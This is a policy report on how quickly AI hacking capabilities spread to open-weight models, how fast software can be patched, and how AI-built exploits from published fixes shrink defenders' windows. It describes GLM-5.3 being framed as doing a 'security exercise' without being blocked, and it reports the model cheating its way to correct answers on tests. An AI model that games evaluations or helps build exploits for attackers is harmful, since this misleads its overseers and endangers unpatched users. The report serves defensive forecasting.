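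AISI first tested the models on 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. It rated 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, though the expert level had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

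AISI also tested the models in The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier on this test was therefore more than seven months, and AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months describes the best open-weight model rather than open-weight models in general.

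AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shortened since then, but the two ranges overlap and the newer range is based on only two models.

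The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek. An attacker could run DeepSeek on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts can partly make up for a weaker model, unless it gets stuck in the same place every time.

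### Why the estimates differ

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2 that summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, which again gives a lag of four months, but matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability. Lyptus Research, which ranks hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The open model in that comparison was GLM-5, from February 2026, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's hacking index.

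| Tests by | Open-weight model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | several | hacking | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | simulated network | nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall ability | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months |
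| Epoch AI | average since January 2026 | overall ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | overall ability | 2 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in June 2026, ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, security researchers found GLM-5.2 on a par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. But an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it. CAISI tested this skill with ExploitBench, in which a model must build the most powerful exploit it can from each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged Mythos by at most ten weeks in some kinds of bug-finding, but was still far behind in building exploits.

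Kimi K3 is another example of why a general lag is a poor substitute for one measured on the capability in question. On Raschka's general index, it was 95 days behind at release. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% in a hacking evaluation, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the evaluation.

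Public tests can overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train with those tests in mind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on a private software test CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests more widely and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also explains that tests can understate open models' abilities, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies that may serve a degraded version. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. AISI used outside providers and still found the same four-month gap on its narrow tasks, so hosting probably made little difference there.

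It is hard to say whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in overall ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Single releases also change the figures a lot. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model, which led American open-weight models on Raschka's index but was 175 days behind at release, almost three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

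### What the lag leaves out

A lag measured during steady progress may not apply to a sudden jump. AISI calls the improvements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 some of the largest it has seen, and warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them. Followers might have needed years if the jump had depended on a secret method or a much larger computing cluster, but GLM-5.3 matched most of the improvement within weeks of that warning. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). That is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, and the three-point gap means little because the two groups ran the test differently.

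Unreleased models make the true lead longer than the published one. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer has a capability for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the true lead is seven months. The extra three months don't delay attackers, and they help only the defenders whom the developer tells.

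Testers may also fail to elicit an open model's full capabilities. Attackers who have the weights can keep training it for their own purposes, and AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes a way to estimate the upper limit. OpenAI retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as good as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats, and it still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3. Such a test is more informative than an ordinary score, though attackers may later discover better methods.

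Scores can also be too high. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that exploits a loophole in a test shows some ingenuity, but not necessarily the skill the test was meant to measure.

AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A good score shows that a model could attack a neglected network, of which there are many, but not that it could stay hidden in a well-run one. Long attacks are also harder than short tasks. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model,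 but completing a scenario once doesn't show that a model can do it reliably.

An attacker needs more than a capable model to run a campaign. The Firefox exploit that Ament and colleagues produced with GLM-5.3 works only on people who visit a particular website, so an attacker also has to set up the site and attract victims. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, uses this example to argue that finding an exploit is one step among many. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, agrees that no single task holds most criminals back, but draws the more worrying conclusion that a private model that nobody monitors could help with all the tasks at once, from the break-in to the spread through a victim's network. Both arguments are reasonable, and they suggest that the attack rate may rise some time after A, by an amount that no test of the model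 alone can predict. The delay can be short for experienced criminals, such as the PaperCut attacker, who directed a DeepSeek model.

### How to forecast an opening date

If a closed model already has the capability, forecasting when an open-weight model will match it requires only the date the capability was demonstrated and a range of lags. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. A forecaster in late July could take that capability as the threshold and estimate when an open-weight model would cross it.

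- AISI's newer range of 4 to 7 months gives 7 August to 7 November 2026.
- Its older range of 6 to 10 months gives 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027.
- The Lyptus figure of 5.7 months gives late September 2026.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, a little under five months after the announcement. Fasano and colleagues judged the model to have strong capabilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. The newer range therefore included the actual delay, while defenders who relied on the older one would have been at least a month late. One success is weak evidence, especially because "of the same kind" is a loose standard. GLM-5.3 would not have met a stricter one, such as reliably completing most of Irregular's 13 scenarios.

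When no model has the capability yet, the forecast also needs a trend. The usual measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. In mid-2025, Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found that the best models had a hacking horizon of 6 minutes, which had been doubling about every 5 months. At that rate, the horizon would have been less than 20 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus Research later found that the best models of that month had a horizon of about 3 hours, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. Part of the difference must come from the method, because Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, acknowledged that the earlier tests gave each model only one attempt.

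Let H be the time horizon of the best closed models on date T, and H* the horizon that would make a model dangerous. Let d be the doubling time and L the lag of open-weight models. Then

opening date = T + d × log₂(H*/H) + L

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 20 hours, AISI's estimate of how long an expert would need for its simulated network. The best closed models of 5 February 2026 had a horizon of 3.1 hours, so 2.7 doublings remained. At 5.7 months per doubling, closed models would reach the threshold about 15 months later, and open-weight models 5.7 months after that.

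The result depends heavily on how many tokens the testers allow. Raising the limit from 2 million to 10 million increased the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which leaves less than one doubling to go.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling time | Lag | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | July 2026 | January 2027 |
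| 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | 4 months | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 3.1 hours | 9.8 months | 10 months | April 2028 | February 2029 |

The larger token budget moves the opening date by ten months, while AISI's range of lags, from 4 to 7 months, moves it by only three. Forecasters would therefore gain more from pinning down the threshold and the attacker's budget than from refining the lag. The later dates in the table already look too late, because the forecast starts from February and the big jump came in April. After a release like Mythos Preview, it makes more sense to measure again and restart the calculation from the new result than to continue the old trend.

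Raschka's 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the newest measurement, but it would be a mistake to use it directly in a forecast about hacking, because Moonshot removed hacking-related data and practice environments from the model's training, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The effect is uncertain, since Ament and colleagues point to early benchmark results suggesting that the model might still be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Until somebody measures the model's lag on hacking tasks directly, 4 to 7 months remains the better central range, with 2 to 10 months as a cautious outer range.

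If a closed model demonstrates a new hacking capability on 5 December 2026, the capability would reach an open-weight model between early April and early July 2027 by the central range, and between February and October by the outer range. The hypothetical hospitals, which need 18 months to defend themselves, would face a window of 11 to 14 months by the central range, so they should start now without waiting for a better forecast. The browser makers, which need 4 months, would have no window by the central range but would be exposed for two months if the lag were only two months. The precise lag matters most to defenders like these, whose lead time is close to it.

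For a rival state with its own AI program, the open-weight date is at best an upper limit on when it gets the capability. To find the real date, analysts would have to estimate the progress of a secret program, as American intelligence had to do with Soviet missiles.

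## How long does it take to defend software, and where does the time go?

Protecting software against a newly found flaw takes from a few days to several years, and some devices never get a fix. AI has greatly sped up finding and confirming flaws, so most of the remaining time goes into releasing fixes and getting people to install them. For part of that time the fix is already public, and attackers can use AI to learn about the flaw from it.

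### One flaw, from discovery to installation

In early 2026, an AI model found a 15-year-old flaw in the Firefox browser's code for handling captions on web forms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes this flaw and several others, including one that was 20 years old. Before users are safe from such a flaw, somebody has to discover it, confirm that it is real, and write, test, release and install a fix.

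AI has helped most with discovery. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released 20 to 30 security fixes a month during 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in April, and Mozilla fixed all 271 in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them.

It is hard to say how much safer this made Firefox. Mozilla doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit each flaw. One severe flaw is also usually not enough to take over the browser, because Firefox runs web pages in a "sandbox", a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla had earlier redesigned part of the browser to block a family of sandbox escapes, and it saw in its logs that AI models tried these escapes many times and failed.

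AI tools used to be bad at confirming the bugs they reported. Until a few months earlier, most AI-written reports that open-source projects received were plausible but wrong, and maintainers needed hours to disprove what a model had written in seconds. Mozilla's newer system makes the model build and run a test that triggers the flaw, which filters out most speculative reports. Engineers still have to remove duplicates and decide which bugs are urgent.

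Fixing software flaws still takes a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others tested the fixes and managed their release. AI can write some fixes too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites successes at Google and Meta, but argues that writing fixes was not the main obstacle to defending most systems. Google's Project Zero finds flaws in other companies' products and usually gives the makers 90 days before publishing them. It reports that the makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws in time, counting some extensions.

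After the release, each organization that uses the software has to find out whether it runs the affected version, test the update with its other systems, and choose a time when an interruption will do little damage. Some also have to wait for another company to supply the update. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, had a simple fix that the owners of ordinary web servers could install quickly. But OpenSSL was also inside firewalls and industrial control systems, whose owners had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its own software. According to Murphy and Stone, that took weeks, and it never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

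### Why a published fix also informs attackers

Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see what a fix changed, and can often work out what the flaw was. The danger is greatest for open-source software such as Firefox, because the corrected code usually appears in public before the update reaches users. Attackers can also compare versions of closed software such as Windows, but this is harder because its makers publish only the finished program, which is more difficult to read than source code.

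The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its being installed on users' machines. If a machine's patch gap is g days and attackers need e days to turn the fix into an exploit, the machine is exposed for

max(0, g − e)

days. This is the window formula again, counted from the day the fix becomes public. The difference is that the defenders' own publication now starts the attackers' clock.

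For a long time, attackers took long enough to exploit newly fixed flaws that people who updated promptly were protected. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used.

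To give away as little as possible, Mozilla keeps its detailed reports private until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*) and labels the fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). This worked better when it took an expert's time to spot the important changes among thousands of routine ones. Cornelißen also mentions a volunteer on the OCaml programming language whose proposed security fix prompted a scan within ten minutes.

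Even keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed may not help much. Open-source projects often prepare fixes under an embargo, in which only a small group knows about the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of it, well before the public fix. A vague rumor used to do little harm, but if it is now enough to find the flaw, embargoes need to be shorter and tighter.

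### Anthropic's experiment with Firefox and Windows

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured e for AI models using 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs inside web pages. They gave each model the public code change and the versions from before and after the fix, but no internet access.

Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of the 18 flaws in the sample. The first took just under an hour, and all eight were ready in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a model that Anthropic sold to the public, produced two with its safeguards off. The typical Firefox fix in the sample was public for 19 days before Mozilla released the version containing it. For the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited first, the wait was 18 days, so users would have been exposed for nearly all of that time.

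The experiment makes attackers look somewhat faster than they would be in practice, because the models attacked the JavaScript engine without the sandbox that surrounds it in the real browser, and the times are the fastest of three attempts. On the other hand, the 19-day median covers only the wait for the release, so the full patch gap was longer for anyone who didn't restart the browser at once.

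With Windows, the models had only the finished programs to compare. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, each of which could let someone with a limited account on a machine take full control of it. Mythos Preview could crash the machine with 18 of them, the first after 31 minutes and the last within six hours. It turned eight into complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models completed one. To use these exploits, an attacker would first need another way onto the machine.

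Microsoft releases most security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Autopatch, its service for automatically updating a company's computers, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of them, and it forces a restart on day 11. That is probably quick for a large organization, but Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the update.

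Microsoft had also rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and used one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to take full control. Microsoft based its ratings on what human attackers could do, so administrators who use such ratings to decide which updates can wait should be more careful with them.

### Epoch AI's experiment with an open-weight model

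Anthropic controlled who could use Mythos Preview, so its results mostly described a future danger. In October, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tried something similar with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. They attacked the whole browser, including its sandbox. To succeed, the model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

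GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Attacking each version cost about $1,000, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. A real attacker might also have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once, and could then share or sell the result. The researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, and no company hosting the model blocked it.

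Against the most recent versions, the model needed an unpublished flaw in addition to the published fixes. According to Cornelißen, it rediscovered that flaw in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The same attack should now be considerably harder, at least until a model finds another flaw to use in its place. The experiment therefore measured the model's ability to find flaws itself as well as its ability to learn from published fixes, and better secrecy about fixes would solve only part of the problem.

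The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. This is mildly encouraging, because an open-weight model could not break into every browser. But Ament and colleagues warn that the approach might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model, and they do not conclude that Chrome is safer.

Criminals can think of using AI to analyze security fixes and generate exploits from them without learning the idea from researchers. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has found a tool designed to do this.

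### Are weekly updates fast enough?

Mozilla has greatly shortened its part of the patch gap. It used to release a major version of Firefox every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller update in between. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced weekly smaller updates in May 2026, partly because finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship. Major versions have come every two weeks since 1 September, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). Chrome now updates weekly as well.

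A simple model gives an idea of how much this helps. Suppose fixes become public at a steady rate, each one ships in the next release, and users install it immediately. If releases are T days apart and attackers need e days (with e less than T), the average exposure per fix is

(T − e)² / 2T

A reasonable value of e for a human expert is 22 days, the median time to build an exploit in a 2017 RAND study cited in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026). For AI, Ament and colleagues' results suggest 12 hours to two days.

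| Time between releases | Time to build an exploit | Average exposure per fix |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 22 days | 0.6 days |
| 28 days | 2 days | 12.1 days |
| 7 days | 2 days | 1.8 days |
| 7 days | 12 hours | 3.0 days |

Against an attacker who needs two days, moving from monthly to weekly releases cuts exposure by about 85%, but users are still worse off than they were with monthly releases and human attackers. Each day a user puts off restarting the browser also adds as much as a day of exposure.

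The model understates Firefox's exposure in one respect. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 only what was public on the day each version came out, and told it to look for fixes that the version did not yet contain. It found such fixes every time, so some fixes were public while Mozilla was shipping a version without them, probably because they were still in testing. Releasing more often does not help when a fix misses the release. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it without rushing the tests, but it is awkward for a project that develops its code in public.

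Faster releases also do nothing about flaws that attackers find first. Ezra and Zhang, who write for the investment firm a16z, cite Mandiant's figures on the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack. That time fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023, and by 2025 the first attack came, on average, a week before disclosure. Ezra and Zhang point out that professional attackers had overtaken defenders before AI agents existed. The average mixes flaws that attackers discovered themselves with flaws they learned about from a fix, so it can't show how much AI has shortened the time to attack for either kind.

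### Who gets left behind

Firefox is close to the best case because it downloads updates by itself and the user only has to restart it. Murphy and Stone write about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. The 32% figure probably understates how many businesses update that quickly, since a small business with no written policy may have computers that update themselves. Still, a two-week policy would be too slow against an attacker who needs two days.

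Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a security team and a policy, but it still failed to fully patch a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. The makers of Struts announced the flaw on 6 March 2017. Equifax started patching at once and thought it had finished within days, but it had missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. The attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither.

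Murphy and Stone think AI could keep an up-to-date list of a company's machines and flag the ones that a new flaw affects, which might have caught the application that Equifax missed. But such a system only helps if a company buys it, connects it to a network unlike any other company's, and acts on its warnings, which the companies that most need it are the least likely to do.

Many of these organizations may have escaped attack so far because attackers lacked time. Ezra and Zhang cite a finding that attackers have used only about 6% of published flaws, which one researcher attributes mostly to a lack of time to exploit the rest. If that is right, cheap AI labor could make small organizations worth attacking for the first time. Murphy and Stone expect many of them to invest in security only after an attack. If thousands are attacked in the same few months, they will compete for the same scarce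 specialists, and D will grow for everyone.

Some owners can't install updates quickly. Medical devices and factory controllers often have to wait for scheduled maintenance, and some devices accept software only from the manufacturer. According to Cornelißen, Ament and colleagues' full report singles out router software and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. When a manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, D has no end date, and the owner can only replace the device, disconnect it or put some other protection in front of it.

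### If both sides speed up equally

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that exploitation can rise even if AI makes attackers and defenders faster by the same factor.

In their model, unpatched flaws wait like customers in a line. A flaw joins the line when somebody discovers or creates it, and leaves when defenders fix it or attackers exploit it. Defenders can fix only a certain number of flaws in a given time, however long the line is. Attackers exploit more flaws when the line is longer, because they have more to choose from.

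In Yun and colleagues' main example, five flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can fix 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.5% of the waiting flaws. They report 2.06 exploits per unit of time. When arrivals, fixes and attacks all become four times as fast, the number of waiting flaws stays the same, but exploits quadruple to 8.24 per unit of time. If only arrivals and attacks speed up, exploits rise to 13.23.

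These figures look too low. If five flaws arrive and defenders fix at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, or the backlog would keep growing. The published figure of 2.06 leaves some flaws unaccounted for, so the table also includes figures calculated by balancing the flaws that arrive against those fixed or exploited. This possible error doesn't affect the fourfold increase.

| What speeds up fourfold | Flaws arriving | Fixes possible | Exploits, as published | Exploits, by the balance |
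|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| Arrivals, fixes and attacks | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| Arrivals and attacks | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |
| Fixes and attacks | 5 | 10 | not calculated | 0.1 |

The last row, which is not in the paper, shows how much the results depend on the rate at which flaws arrive. When everything speeds up, attackers still exploit half of all flaws, but there are four times as many flaws per unit of time. If arrivals stay at five while fixes and attacks speed up, defenders can fix flaws faster than new ones appear. The queue of unfixed flaws almost disappears, and attackers exploit only about 2% of flaws.

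Whether AI increases arrivals depends on whether the flaws are in old or new code. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, so finding them faster brings exploits forward without adding to the total, and each fix leaves fewer to find. Mozilla's 423 fixes in April seem to be partly a result of this faster searching, since some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, although Mozilla says it has not yet found them all. New code adds more flaws, so arrivals will stay high if AI helps people write several times as much software with the same number of flaws per line. Rewriting old programs in safer languages would reduce arrivals.

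Yun and colleagues tested their model on records of more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects from 2016 to 2024, and it closely reproduced the length of the line. But the records contain no attacks, so the test can't confirm anything about exploitation. They also end when a project fixes its code, before anyone has installed the fix. The model treats all flaws as equally serious and removes each one after its first exploit, although attackers keep using a flaw as long as unpatched machines remain. Yun and colleagues say that allowing repeated exploits would not change their conclusions.

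In the data, most software flaws don't stay open for long, but a few stay open far longer than the average repair time would suggest. Reducing that average may therefore do little about these flaws, which give attackers the most time.

### A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) measured attack and defense directly in 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had to protect a vulnerable server and attack the other team's identical one. Matches lasted 15 minutes.

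Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3%) fixed at least one flaw in their own server and 13 (28.3%) broke into the other team's, so defense was clearly ahead by that measure. But only 11 teams (23.9%) fixed a flaw and kept their server's services running throughout, and only 7 (15.2%) did both and also kept the attacker out. Chance could explain the difference between each of these two figures and the 28.3% that broke in.

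Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, which is too strong a conclusion from 46 teams. The results are compatible with attackers being 30 percentage points ahead of complete defense, or 4 points behind it. The definitions are debatable too. A team that fixed nothing but was never broken into counts as a failed defense, although that outcome would satisfy the system's owner. Fixing one flaw is an easy standard, because an attacker may need only one of the others.

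The contest also left out most of what makes defense slow. The defenders had full control of their servers from the start, and their fixes took effect immediately, so they didn't have to wait for a release or consult a hospital. The attackers had only the server's address and 15 minutes, which is little time for an attack with several stages. Both sides used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and would do better with a current one.

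The defenders often damaged their own servers. Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep their services fully available, often because an agent had changed settings that were already correct. A successful attack decided only 3 of the 11 matches that had a winner. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a hospital would still have good reason to test an AI-written fix before installing it, and testing takes time.

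## Have the AI warnings of 2026 been borne out, or were they inflated?

The warnings have been partly borne out. Hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview spread about as soon as the company said they would, and criminals have used AI agents to break into hundreds of organizations. But the disaster some predicted had not happened by the end of October 2026, two months after a model with similar abilities became free to download. Several warnings were also too vague to be proved wrong.

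### What the warnings predicted

When announcing Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic wrote that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe." Lambert quotes this with two other warnings from the same week. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said Mythos would show attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software, and that it "would be chaos." Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

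In June, the Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) also issued a warning. In August, Brockman said open-weight models were a few months behind the frontier and urged companies to use those months.

| Date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic: the capabilities will spread | "not be long" | A similar open-weight model came out in under five months |
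| 7 April | Anthropic: the fallout could be severe | none | Nothing could contradict "could" |
| 9–10 April | Mowshowitz and Wiblin: chaos or disaster if attackers get Mythos | none | Attackers can get something similar, with limited known harm |
| August | Brockman: open-weight models will match the frontier | a few months | Still open, since a lag of 4 to 7 months ends between December and March |

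The predictions about spread did better than the predictions about harm, partly because they were easier to check. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights. But nobody said in April how many break-ins would count as chaos, so people can still disagree about whether the autumn was chaotic.

### Epoch AI's audit of Mythos Preview

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what the model could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) weighed the public evidence on two separate skills, building exploits for known flaws and finding new ones.

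The evidence clearly supported the warnings about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, models would have reached its level in about November 2026. Defenders who had planned by the trend had about seven months less to prepare than they expected.

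The sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the similar scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and some tests were too easy for both models to show a difference. On the full index, GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. That interval overlaps with Mythos Preview's, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is less certain than the fact that it was ahead of trend.

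The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because the best models had nearly maxed out every good test. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws reported by 21 notable organizations. The count was about 2.4 times its 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing had just given defenders up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running it.

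The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic publicized. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding the flawed piece among millions of lines.

Mythos Preview found only one flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and it was low-severity. It also raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. That may be right, but curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The result can't show how well Mythos Preview would do on the neglected software inside a hospital device.

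Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities were more than hype. The model's main practical advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious, which saves a lot of work for the people who check its reports. Epoch AI also predicted that if such abilities became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. GLM-5.3 made such abilities widely available less than three months later.

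Each reported flaw is one that somebody found and told the maker about, so the count goes up when defenders are doing well. The rise in reports therefore doesn't by itself show that danger has risen, and evidence of harm has to come from attacks.

### The PaperCut campaign

The strongest evidence of AI's part in an attack comes from the PaperCut campaign that began on 31 August. GreyNoise's timeline, often accurate to the second, shows the attacker downloading the maker's advisory and the versions of the software from before and after the fix, comparing them, and testing exploits on servers in Africa. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* traced attacks on the same flaws to a server the operator had left exposed. Files on the server listed finished work, obstacles and ideas to try next, like the notes a coding agent keeps for itself.

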